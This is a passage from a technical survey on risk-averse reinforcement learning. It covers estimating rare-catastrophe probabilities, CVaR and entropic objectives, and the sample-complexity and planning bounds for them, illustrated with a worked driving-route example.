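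The third prior comes from *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), which considers a tester who expects p to be about 1 in 1,000 and picks a prior with that mean. Even when p was exactly 1 in 1,000, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time, because this prior puts most of its weight on values much closer to zero. The paper recommends setting the prior's peak, rather than its mean, to the expected value. A prior can also put too little weight near zero. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) shows that if the prior density falls exponentially fast as p approaches zero, the tester needs an enormous amount of data to conclude that a small p is small.

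*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to the prior. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the tester states only the beliefs they can justify and takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. The resulting estimate may be too pessimistic to use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses cases where the method gives software a zero probability of handling its future demands, even after the software has handled most of its past demands.

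### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the value V(s), a single average, with the full distribution of the return from state s. The random return Z(s) has the same distribution as r + Z(s′), which is the Bellman equation without the average. An agent with this distribution can calculate any risk measure from it.

Quantile methods store the distribution as m numbers. The i-th number is the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2m) and represents a share 1/m of all episodes. With 51 quantiles, the lowest level is about 0.01, so even a perfectly trained network would store 51 copies of 10 for the short route and give a CVaR of 10 at every α. The value −1,000 first appears with 5,000 quantiles, where it represents 1 episode in 5,000, twice its true frequency.

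Using more quantiles puts the outermost ones closer to the ends of the distribution, where they are harder to estimate. If the estimated fraction of returns below some value is off by δ, the quantile estimate there is off by about δ/f, where f is the density of returns at that value. In a thin tail f is small, so a small error in the fraction causes a large error in the quantile.

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proved that with m quantiles and n samples of every action in every state, the largest error in any quantile grows no faster than √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. By this bound, doubling the number of quantiles requires twice the data for the same accuracy. A few months later, *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) showed that this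 error does not grow with m if the density of each reward stays above some positive level. If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, the average error over all quantiles still does not grow with m, because each quantile has a weight of only 1/m. Measures that emphasise the largest errors do grow with m in some problems, whatever the estimator. CVaR at a small α depends only on the outermost quantiles, so it can be inaccurate even when the average error is small. Both papers assume continuous rewards with positive density throughout the range, so their results do not cover the short route.

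Training adds further errors. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a popular method fits each quantile to a few target values, which the network calculates from its own estimates for the next state. Biases in those estimates can therefore accumulate.

### Checking learned distributions against the truth

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) measured how well such networks predict risk. Prasad trained 33 agents with three distributional methods (QR-DQN, C51 and IQN) on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Prasad then looked for states where the network predicted that each of the two actions with the highest averages would be better than the other at some quantiles. In such states, a risk-averse agent might choose differently from one that maximises the average. To find the true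 distributions, Prasad restarted the game from each selected state 2,000 times per action.

Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of these predictions, depending on the method and the game, and confirmed none. The correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was close to zero. In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the network still predicted different risks for the two actions.

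The same test did confirm real risks in a simpler task, a corridor where the agent repeatedly chose between a fixed reward and a coin toss for visible stakes. There it confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, with a correlation of 0.92. But a coin toss is very different from a rare event. The games also contained few if any real trade-offs of the predicted size, so the study mostly measured false alarms rather than missed catastrophes.

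Prasad also checked how often the action with the higher predicted CVaR at α = 0.1 was truly the safer one, in those of the most strongly flagged states where the true difference was clear. The comparison is with simply taking the action with the higher predicted average:

| Game | QR-DQN, by CVaR | QR-DQN, by average | C51, by CVaR | C51, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
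| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

Each figure is based on only 14 to 35 states, but following the predicted CVaR was clearly harmful in Seaquest. Prasad found no way to tell beforehand whether following it would help. Training the agent to maximise CVaR did not make the predictions more accurate. Averaging five networks reduced the false trade-offs, mainly in Asterix, but left the correlation near zero. Rescaling the predictions removed false trade-offs only by shrinking all predicted trade-offs until none was large enough to matter. Prasad concludes that the predicted spread contains no usable information about the true risk in these games.

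### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

An agent that cannot measure its uncertainty can still plan for the possibility that its model is wrong by some factor. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that optimising static CVaR already does this. The CVaR at level α equals the lowest average return that an adversary could force by multiplying the probability of each transition, if the product of the factors along any trajectory is at most 1/α.

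On the short route with α = 0.001, the adversary can multiply the probability of catastrophe by 1,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The average return is then 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91, the same as the CVaR. In the variant with two faults, the adversary must split the factor of 1/α between the brake failure and the icy bend, whereas iterated CVaR allows the full factor at both.

The theorem gives a second reason to maximise CVaR. If the agent estimates p as 0.0001 and the true value is at most 0.1, the average return of the short route is at least −91. Maximising CVaR protects the average return under the true model, but not the tail. For the agent's CVaR at α = 0.01 to hold even if catastrophes are ten times as likely as estimated, it has to plan with α = 0.001, because the two factors, 100 and 10, multiply.

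An estimated probability of zero stays zero whatever factor multiplies it. After 10,000 trips without a catastrophe, an agent that estimates p by counting therefore gets a CVaR of 10 for the short route at every α. A small positive estimate lets CVaR protect the agent again. The third prior in the table above gives an estimate of 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too low, but the short route's CVaR at α = 0.001 is then 8.99 and the agent takes the long route.

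### Learning from data without failures

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Developers use it where experiments would be dangerous, which is also where the people collecting the data take the most care to avoid failures. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies coverage as the central problem. If the recorded behaviour never enters a region of states, the data contain no information about what to do there.

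One response is to stay close to the recorded behaviour. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) describes unfamiliar actions as a major cause of catastrophic failures in offline learning, and combines a CVaR objective with a term that rewards imitating the data. This does not help when the recorded behaviour is dangerous but has avoided catastrophe by luck. An agent that imitates 10,000 clean trips on the short route will keep taking it. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) instead trains an ensemble of models and makes the policy averse both to uncertainty about the model and to randomness in the environment. This can prevent a catastrophe only if at least one model gives it a positive probability.

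In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed every unsafe sample from the data for 17 simulated robot tasks. The six existing methods they tried, including plain imitation, each produced safe policies on between 0 and 3 of the tasks. Part of the problem is that some states are safe when recorded but lead unavoidably to a violation. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the data show a fast approach to the wall and no collision.

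Their solution uses knowledge from outside the data. A language model turns a description of the safety rule into a function that marks states as unsafe, with a margin for caution. A learned model of the robot's movement then simulates what would have happened next, so the agent can train on simulated violations. Adding this to three of the methods raised the number of safe tasks from 2 to 8, from 1 to 12 and from 0 to 15, but the most successful combination also lowered the average normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the language model's function. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below a limit, even if it sometimes violated the rule. Someone must also be able to describe the danger in advance.

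A change in conditions between training and use causes the same difficulty. If all 10,000 clean trips took place in summer, they provide no evidence about ice. Planning with CVaR accounts for a known danger becoming up to 1/α times as common in winter, but not for a danger missing from the agent's model.

### Guarantees without assumptions about the distribution

Conformal prediction uses past data to bound the next outcome without assuming a shape for the distribution. To bound the next return from below at level α, the tester sorts n past returns and takes the k-th lowest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If the next trip is made under the same conditions, its return falls below this value with probability at most α. On a clean record of 10,000 trips with α = 0.001, the bound is the tenth-lowest return, which is 10. The guarantee holds, since fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 returns less than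 10, but it does not limit how low those returns can be.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that when the permitted failure rate α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, the only valid lower bound is minus infinity. The guarantee also averages over situations, so a bound that holds for 99.9% of all trips might fail on every icy one. Pasche and colleagues get finite bounds by extrapolating with a generalized Pareto tail and adding a margin for the uncertainty in its fit. They calibrated the method on 10 years of daily flow in the river Aare in Bern and tested it on the following 38 years. At the 99.99% level, the flow exceeded their bounds on no more than the permitted 1.4 days, while the standard method gave infinite bounds. They left out the years after 1999 because the distribution had shifted. *Extrapolation in Statistical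 Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method's coverage guarantee holds only asymptotically and depends on assumptions about the tail.

Bounding CVaR requires some assumption about how bad outcomes can be, because a catastrophe that is missing from the data can still account for most of the CVaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) makes an assumption about the tail to bound CVaR, but not to bound VaR.

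Suppose the tester knows that no return can be below −1,000. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derived bounds for CVaR that shift the whole observed distribution by a safety margin, as *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) explains. For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence, the margin is a probability of 0.012, which is assigned to the worst possible return. This fills the entire tail at α = 0.001, so the bound is −1,000, the limit the tester already knew. The margin shrinks to 0.001 only after about 1.5 million trips. A tester who decides beforehand to count only returns below 10 can use the 3/n rule instead and get a bound of −293.

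Some guarantees cover the training data rather than the risk of the policy trained on it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select recorded episodes for a policy to imitate and use 200 safety labels to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. The method certified a selection on 4 of 15 tasks and issued no certificate for the others. The resulting policies met their cost limits on 12 tasks, but the certificate does not guarantee that they will. Certifying an unsafe share below 1 in 10,000 in a large dataset would require labelling about 23,000 of the selected episodes and finding all of them safe.

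Most of these guarantees fail if conditions change. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly but requires losses whose order carries no information. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its controller adjusts a single caution setting after every decision, based on the resulting loss. If losses are bounded, then after T decisions the CVaR of all losses so far can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the order of the losses.

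For small α, the constant in front of 1/√T is roughly 1/(4α²). Guaranteeing an excess below a tenth of the range of losses takes about 100,000 decisions at α = 0.1 and about 6 trillion at α = 0.001. The controller may do better in practice, but it learns about a catastrophe only after one happens.

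## How many samples it takes to learn a risk-averse policy

A learning agent must compare many policies and decide which ones to gather data on. If it maximises static CVaR, it needs about 1/α times as many episodes as an agent that maximises the average return. Under iterated CVaR and the entropic measure, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with episode length. If it maximises the worst possible return, no fixed number of samples is enough in every problem.

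### Regret and sample complexity

Suppose the agent follows policy πₖ in episode k, and let CVaR* be the best CVaR that any policy achieves. Its regret after K episodes is the sum

Σ (CVaR* − CVaR(πₖ)), for k = 1 to K.

If the regret over K episodes is at most C√K, the average loss per episode is at most C/√K, which falls below ε after C²/ε² episodes. Making C 10 times larger therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed to guarantee this by 100.

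Other papers count the samples a learner needs to find, with a stated probability, a policy within ε of the best. Many of them give the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner can therefore sample what happens after a brake failure directly, whereas an online learner has to reach that state by acting from the start of an episode.

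In the bounds below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. In discounted processes, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Constants and logarithms are omitted unless stated.

### Two coins that are hard to tell apart

Wang and colleagues derived their lower bound for static CVaR from a choice between coins that pay 1 on success and 0 on failure. The first coin fails with probability α, so the worst fraction α of its outcomes are all failures and its CVaR is 0. The second fails with probability α − ε, so successes make up the remaining ε of its worst fraction α and its CVaR is ε/α.

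The number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart depends on how much evidence each toss provides. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is at most 2ε²/α here. The learner therefore needs on the order of α/ε² tosses. Writing the gap in CVaR as Δ = ε/α, so that ε = αΔ, gives

α/(αΔ)² = 1/(αΔ²).

For example, at α = 0.01, a coin that fails 1% of the time has a CVaR of 0, and one that fails 0.9% of the time has a CVaR of 0.1. Each toss provides about 0.000054 units of evidence for telling them apart, so the learner needs about 18,500 tosses to collect one unit. A learner comparing only averages would need about 50 tosses to collect as much evidence on coins that succeed 50% and 60% of the time, whose averages also differ by 0.1.

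The full proof uses two problems, each with A coins. In the first, coin 1 fails with probability α − ε and every other coin fails with probability α. Over K episodes, the learner tosses at least one of these other coins no more than K/(A − 1) times on average. The second problem is the same except that this coin fails with probability α − 2ε, which makes it the best.

Only tosses of the neglected coin help the learner work out which problem it faces, and together they provide at most 8Kε²/((A − 1)α) units of evidence. Setting ε² = (A − 1)α/(8K) limits this to one unit, too little to tell the problems apart reliably. But the learner cannot do well in both. If it tosses coin 1 in more than half of the episodes, it loses at least ε/α each time in the second problem. If it tosses coin 1 less often, it loses ε/α in at least half of the episodes in the first. Its regret in one of the two problems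 is therefore of order Kε/α, which works out as

√((A − 1)K/α).

### Rewards that arrive only in the last step

Wang and colleagues use a tree in which every action leads to a new branch to extend this result to decision processes. The agent takes H actions without reward, then tosses a coin specific to that sequence. The branches contain no information about the coins, so the task is a bandit, a one-step choice among actions with unknown payoffs, with A^H actions.

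With two actions and ten steps, the tree has 1,023 states and 1,024 coins. In general A^H − 1 = (A − 1)S, so replacing the number of coins in the earlier bound gives a regret of at least order √(SAK/α). Converted to episodes, this is

SA/(αε²).

Returns here lie between 0 and 1. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2,000 episodes for an agent that maximises average return, compared with 200,000 for a risk-averse agent at α = 0.01 and 2 million at α = 0.001. At α = 0.01, it gives about 20 million episodes for the ten-step tree and about 21 billion for a twenty-step tree.

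The exponential growth comes from the tree rather than from the sparse reward alone. With two actions available at each step, a twenty-step task on a map with 100 positions also has about a million action sequences, but they all pass through the same 100 positions. An agent that explores systematically can pool what it learns about each position, so SA is only 200 and the formula gives 2 million episodes. In the tree, every sequence leads to a different place, so the agent cannot pool what it learns from different sequences.

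### The matching upper bound

Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, that comes close to the lower bound. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, treats the reward collected so far as part of the state, and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It then follows the policy with the best CVaR under these optimistic estimates.

Optimism makes the agent treat an unfamiliar action as safe until the data show otherwise. On the short route, it would keep driving until it had seen enough catastrophes to change its estimate. A regret bound limits the total loss in CVaR over all episodes but does not prevent catastrophes in the early ones, so Wang and colleagues overstate the protection when they describe low regret as a guarantee of safe exploration.

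For arbitrary returns, they proved a regret bound of order √(SAK)/α, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/√α. To remove this factor, they assumed that the returns of every policy have a continuous distribution with a density above some positive minimum. Under this assumption, the b that the algorithm chooses in the formula b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α is close to the true α-quantile. The shortfall (b − X)⁺ is then positive in only about a fraction α of episodes, so its variance is of order α instead of 1.

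The short route and the coins in the lower bound both violate this assumption. For the coin that fails with probability α, every b between 0 and 1 gives the same CVaR, so b cannot be identified from any amount of data. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) reached the same two rates by reducing the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, and needed continuity for the better rate.

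*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the assumption without changing the algorithm, by bounding the variance of the shortfall without locating the quantile. No return is negative, so b = 0 produces no shortfall and an estimated CVaR of 0. The algorithm picks the b with the highest estimated CVaR, so that estimate must be at least 0, which requires the estimated average shortfall to be at most αb. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its average and is therefore at most α plus the estimation error.

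This closes the gap only when K is very large. Chen's complete bound is

√(SAK/α) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α,

and the terms divided by α can dominate for a long time. The first term becomes the largest once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, this takes about 40 billion episodes.

### Iterated CVaR and states the agent rarely visits

An online learner can find iterated CVaR far more expensive. Du and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after at most

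min(1/w, 1/α^(H−1)) × H³S²A/(α²ε²)

episodes. Here w is the smallest probability, above zero, with which any policy visits any state at a given step. At α = 0.05 and H = 5, the factor 1/α^(H−1) is 20⁴, or 160,000. They also constructed problems in which every algorithm needs at least A/(α^(H−1)ε²) episodes, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this factor in general.

As in the example with two faults, a factor of up to 1/α applies at each of the H − 1 transitions before the last action of an H-step episode. If the agent reaches a state only after four events in a row that each have probability 0.05, it visits that state once in 160,000 episodes on average, yet the value of the whole policy can depend entirely on what the agent does there. Static CVaR multiplies the probability of the episode by at most 20 in total, so the same state gets a weight of at most 1 in 8,000.

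One of Du and colleagues' hard problems is a chain of states. Each state leads to the next with probability μ and otherwise usually to a good ending. Moving down the chain is the worst outcome, and because μ is greater than α, it fills the tail at every step. The value of the first state therefore depends on the action taken in the last state. The actions in the last state differ only slightly, like the coins, and the agent can try them only after moving all the way down the chain.

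The two-fault variant of the short route has the same structure if the driver can choose what to do after the brakes fail. At α = 0.01, trips with brake failure make up the worst 1%, so iterated CVaR depends entirely on that choice, yet the driver faces it on only 1 trip in 100. If every policy that can reach a state visits it fairly often, w is large and the exponential factor disappears from the bound.

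### Iterated CVaR with a generative model

A generative model removes the wait, since the learner can start from the last state of the chain as often as it likes. Deng and colleagues analysed a simple method that draws N next states for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and solves the iterated Bellman equation as if these estimates were correct. It needs at most

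SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²)

samples. At α = 0.05, the factor for risk is 400 instead of 160,000. If α is at least γ, the bound improves to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as for maximising the average.

For small α, Deng and colleagues' lower bound is close to SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²), which leaves a gap of 1/α. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (May 2026), Mortensen and Talebi derived a lower bound of SA/((1 − γ)²α²ε²) for small ε and concluded that 1/α² is the correct dependence. Their bound depends more weakly on the horizon than Deng and colleagues' does, so neither bound is better in all cases.

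A short calculation contradicts the conclusion about α. The error of a CVaR estimate shrinks as 1/√(αN) for single transitions, just as it does for whole episodes. With N samples of a state and action, the error in the CVaR of the next state's value is therefore about 1/((1 − γ)√(αN)). Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this form for every bounded random variable. The errors of successive steps add up, which multiplies them by at most another 1/(1 − γ). The error in the best achievable value is then below ε once N is about

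1/((1 − γ)⁴αε²).

When α is small enough, this is fewer samples than any method needs under Mortensen and Talebi's bound. Choosing a policy from the estimated values adds factors of the horizon but not of α. The two results cannot both be right, so 1/α² is a safe upper bound, but the true dependence is probably 1/α, as in static CVaR.

### Learning the worst possible return

In the limit as α goes to 0, where only the worst possible return counts, the bounds above become infinite. But Deng and colleagues found that

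SA/p_min

samples are both necessary and sufficient, where p_min is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all. They assume that α is no larger than p_min. The learner then needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. Once it has seen each of them, it can calculate the best policy exactly, and so the bound contains neither ε nor γ.

On the short route, where p_min is 0.0001, this again comes to about 30,000 trips for 95% confidence. Du and colleagues proved a similar result for online learning, showing that their algorithm's regret stops growing after a certain number of episodes. The algorithm takes the worst outcome seen so far as the worst possible, so it can overestimate an action but not underestimate it. It keeps choosing an overrated action until the bad outcome occurs, then avoids that action if a better one exists.

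Mortensen and Talebi proved that no number of samples is enough to learn the worst possible return in every problem. Their example has a state that leads to a good outcome with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, so the worst return is good if p is 1 and bad if p is any lower. A learner that sees N good outcomes in a row has to call the state safe to be right when p is 1. But if the bad outcome has probability 1/(100N), the learner sees the same record 99% of the time and wrongly calls the state safe.

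The two results are consistent because Deng and colleagues fix p_min before counting samples. If p_min is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 trips become 300 million, and without a lower limit on p_min, the number of trips is unbounded. A learner that doesn't know p_min also can't tell when it has seen enough samples. Du and colleagues left open the problem of identifying the best policy in this setting, partly because they found it hard to say when an algorithm should stop.

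CVaR at a fixed α does not have this problem. An outcome of probability p changes CVaR by at most p/α times the range of returns, so the learner can ignore outcomes with probabilities far below αε. Mortensen and Talebi describe exactly which risk measures can be learned within a large family called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

max over η of ( η + E[u(X − η)] ).

The utility function u sets the penalty for falling short of η. For CVaR, u(t) is t/α when t is negative and 0 otherwise, which gives the formula with b. When u is minus infinity for any shortfall, the measure is the worst possible return. If u is finite everywhere, a fixed number of samples is enough for a given accuracy and confidence. If u is minus infinity anywhere, no fixed number is enough, except in special cases where the measure is just the average. The impossibility also holds when the measure is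 applied once to the whole return.

When u is finite, the general upper bound grows with the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the penalty for the largest possible shortfall. This penalty is polynomial in the horizon for CVaR and for the average minus half the variance, but exponential for the entropic measure.

### Why the entropic measure has an exponential cost

Suppose an episode returns H normally and 0 after a failure of probability p. The entropic measure takes the logarithm of

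(1 − p)e^(−βH) + p.

Ordinary episodes contribute almost nothing to this sum when βH is large, so a failure with probability e^(−βH) roughly doubles the sum and lowers the measure by about 0.69/β. The learner has to detect failures that rare, which takes on the order of e^(βH) episodes.

On the short route, the returns span 1,010. At β = 0.01, a catastrophe with probability 1 in 24,000 would lower the entropic measure by about 69, and at β = 0.02, one with probability 1 in 590 million would lower it by about 35. Doubling β squares the number of trips needed to see such an event.

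Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first regret bounds for this measure in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that if an algorithm's regret grows as the square root of time, it must also depend exponentially on β and H. This dependence is not due to the choice of units, because the logarithm keeps every policy's value between 0 and H for any β.

The regret bounds for their own algorithms were much larger than the lower bound, because they contained the factor (e^(3βH²) − 1)/(βH²). A year later, some of the same researchers rewrote the Bellman equation in terms of exponentials of the values and replaced the factor with (e^(βH) − 1)/(βH). For β = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor falls from about a trillion to 1.7.

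*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed by learners with a generative model. Its upper bounds grow as e^(2β/(1−γ)) and its lower bounds as e^(β/(1−γ)), which leaves a gap of a factor of two in the exponent. When β/(1−γ) = 10, these exponential terms are about 485 million and 22,000.

Two papers from 2026 closed this gap. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, kept the earlier algorithm and analysed it more carefully. They proved that

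SA e^(β/(1−γ)) / ((1 − γ)²β²ε²)

samples are enough to estimate the best achievable values. Finding a good policy takes up to 1/(1 − γ)² times as many. The upper and lower bounds now differ only by powers of the horizon.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, studied online learners that want to find a good policy and then stop. Their lower bound for small ε is of order

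SAH e^(βG) / ε²

episodes, where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. In the hard problem for a risk-averse agent, failures have a probability of about e^(−βH), as in the calculation above. Their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithms. It uses tighter exploration bonuses and a new rule for deciding when to stop.

Replacing H with G makes a large difference when rewards are sparse. If a task has 100 steps and β is 0.1, a reward of 1 at every step makes the exponential factor e^10, or about 22,000. If the agent can receive a reward of 1 only at the end, the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.1. The sparse reward may still be hard to find, but risk aversion adds little to the number of samples needed unless β times that reward is large.

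### The bounds together

For small ε, the table gives the number of samples that the hardest problems require and the number known to be enough. A sample is an episode for online learners and a transition for learners with a generative model. The entropic row for a generative model is for estimating the optimal values.

| Objective | Learner | Required in the worst case | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
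| Average return | generative model | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Static CVaR, returns from 0 to 1 | online | SA/(αε²) | SA/(αε²) |
| Iterated CVaR | online | A/(α^(H−1)ε²) | H³S²A/(α^(H+1)ε²) |
| Iterated CVaR, small α | generative model | SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) |
| Worst return, known p_min | generative model | SA/p_min | SA/p_min |
| Worst return, no limit on p_min | generative model | no finite number | no finite number |
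| Entropic | generative model | SA e^(β/(1−γ))/(β²ε²) | SA e^(β/(1−γ))/((1 − γ)²β²ε²) |
| Entropic | online | SAH e^(βG)/ε² | SAH e^(βG)/ε² |

The table leaves out Mortensen and Talebi's lower bound for iterated CVaR because of the contradiction described above.

### Worst cases and ordinary problems

A lower bound of this kind means that for every algorithm, at least one problem is difficult. The researchers build these problems around the risk measure, with failure probabilities close to α for CVaR and close to e^(−βH) for the entropic measure, and many real problems are easier.

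At α = 0.01, for example, the two routes differ in CVaR by 9.1, or 0.9% of the range of returns. With two actions and a single decision, the formula A/(αε²) gives about 2.5 million trips. But the agent usually needs only about 30,000, as calculated earlier, because catastrophes fill only a hundredth of the tail instead of all of it, which makes the variance about a hundred times smaller. An agent could plan for the smaller number only if it already knew roughly how common catastrophes are.

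The formulas also show how the number of episodes needed grows, rather than how many to plan for. With the constants included, Wang and colleagues' lower bound for two coins at α = 0.01 does not rule out an average loss below 0.1 after four episodes, although telling such coins apart takes thousands of tosses. Chen's upper bound has constants of 25, 300 and 400 on its three terms, as well as powers of a logarithm. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 26 trillion episodes, so it guarantees nothing before then, even if the algorithm performs well.

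All of these results assume a table with a separate entry for each state. Wang et al. and Chen also assume that the agent knows the distribution of rewards for each action and has to learn only the transitions. On the short route, such an agent would know before seeing any catastrophe that one yields 1,010 less reward than an ordinary trip. An agent that has to learn both the size and the probability of that loss faces a harder problem than these upper bounds cover.

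## Computing a risk-averse policy when the model is known

An agent that knows every probability and reward needs no data, but finding the policy with the best static CVaR can still take far more computation than finding the one with the best average return. Most of the extra computation comes from tracking the reward collected so far. When reward arrives only at the end of an episode, there is nothing to track, and planning becomes almost as easy as for the average.

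### Why working backwards fails for CVaR

The Bellman equation works because the average return is a weighted sum of the averages from the possible next states:

E[X] = Σ P(s′) E[X | s′].

Raising the average from any one of these states can only raise the total, so the agent can choose the best action in s′ without considering how it got there or what might have happened instead.

CVaR lacks this property, because the worst fraction α of all episodes rarely consists of the worst fraction α of the episodes that continue from each next state. Suppose an agent delivers parcels, and customers cancel half of the orders before the vehicle reaches the fork between the short and the long route. A cancelled order gives a return of 0, and the objective is to maximise static CVaR at α = 0.2.

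At the fork, the short route has a CVaR of 10 − 0.101/0.2 = 9.495 and the long route has 9, so the agent prefers the short one. Before departure, the cancelled trips are more than enough to fill the worst fifth of episodes. A plan to take the long route therefore has a CVaR of 0. Under a plan to take the short route, 0.00005 of all episodes end in catastrophe, and the CVaR is

(0.00005 × (−1,000) + 0.19995 × 0) / 0.2 = −0.25.

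The better choice changes from the long route before departure to the short route at the fork, an example of time inconsistency. The short route's only advantage is an extra 1 on ordinary trips, but before departure no ordinary trip is in the worst fifth, so only the catastrophe counts. An agent that works backwards chooses the short route at the fork and gets −0.25 instead of the long route's 0.

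Static CVaR can also make an agent indifferent to avoidable costs. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives an example in which half of the episodes have a cost of 0.4, and in the other half the agent chooses between a cost of 0 and a cost of 0.2. Both choices have the same CVaR at α = 0.5, because the worst half of the episodes is the same. Penalising variance can be worse. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent that receives unexpectedly large early rewards may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small.

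### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Bäuerle and Ott restored the Bellman equation by using the second definition of CVaR, the maximum over b of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α. The agent maximises over both b and its policy, and the order does not matter. It can therefore first find, for each b, the policy with the smallest average shortfall, E[(b − X)⁺], and then choose the best b.

For a fixed b, the only relevant fact about the past is how much of b the agent still has to earn. This is the remaining budget, and a reward r reduces it from b to b − r. Let W(s, b) be the smallest average shortfall the agent can achieve from state s with remaining budget b. At the end of an episode W is b, or 0 if b is negative. Before that,

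W(s, b) = min over a of E[W(s′, b − r)].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation in which each state is a pair (s, b). The agent solves it backwards for every budget b, then picks the starting b that maximises b − W(s₀, b)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. Bäuerle and Ott proved that the best policy depends on the past only through s and b.

In the delivery example, the best starting b is 0, and b is still 0 at the fork. The short route then has an average shortfall of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 and the long route has none, so the agent takes the long route as planned. An agent that fixes b instead of α, and updates b after every reward, never has a reason to change its plan.

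Because the shortfall enters only at the end, this form fails in a process that runs forever. An algorithm that starts with W = 0 everywhere never moves away from it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, proved that zero is the only bounded solution. They instead reward the agent at each step for reducing the remaining shortfall, by

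b⁺ − (b − r)⁺,

where b⁺ is b or zero, whichever is larger. With a budget of 10, rewards of 4, 8 and 3 then count as 4, 6 and 0. The sum is always the starting b⁺ minus the final shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

### The number of budgets

The number of possible budgets can be enormous. Suppose the reward at step k is either 0 or 2ᵏ, with k running from 0 to 19. Every sequence of rewards has a different total, so after twenty steps there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible budgets for each starting b. With thirty steps there are over a billion.

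Small whole-number rewards are much easier to handle. If every reward is an integer between −K and K, the total over T steps is an integer between −KT and KT, so it can take at most 2KT + 1 values. With 100 steps and K = 10, that is 2,001 values. Algorithms that rely on this bound are pseudopolynomial, meaning their running time grows with the size of the rewards and not just with the number of digits needed to write them down.

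Rounding can reduce the number of budgets. If the agent rounds each reward down to a multiple of δ, the total falls by at most Tδ, and so does the CVaR of every policy at any α. The best policy for the rounded rewards is therefore within Tδ of the true optimum. In the twenty-step example, about 2,000 budgets are enough to keep the error within 1% of the range of returns. Muni and colleagues round the budget instead of the rewards and prove that the error is proportional to the grid spacing.

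Rare catastrophes make this kind of accuracy less useful because they widen the range. On the short route, 1% of the range is about 10, while the ordinary returns of the two routes differ by only 1. Keeping the error below 1 over twenty steps requires δ below 0.05, and therefore about 20,000 budgets. That is still manageable for a small process, but the agent needs a value for each budget in every state.

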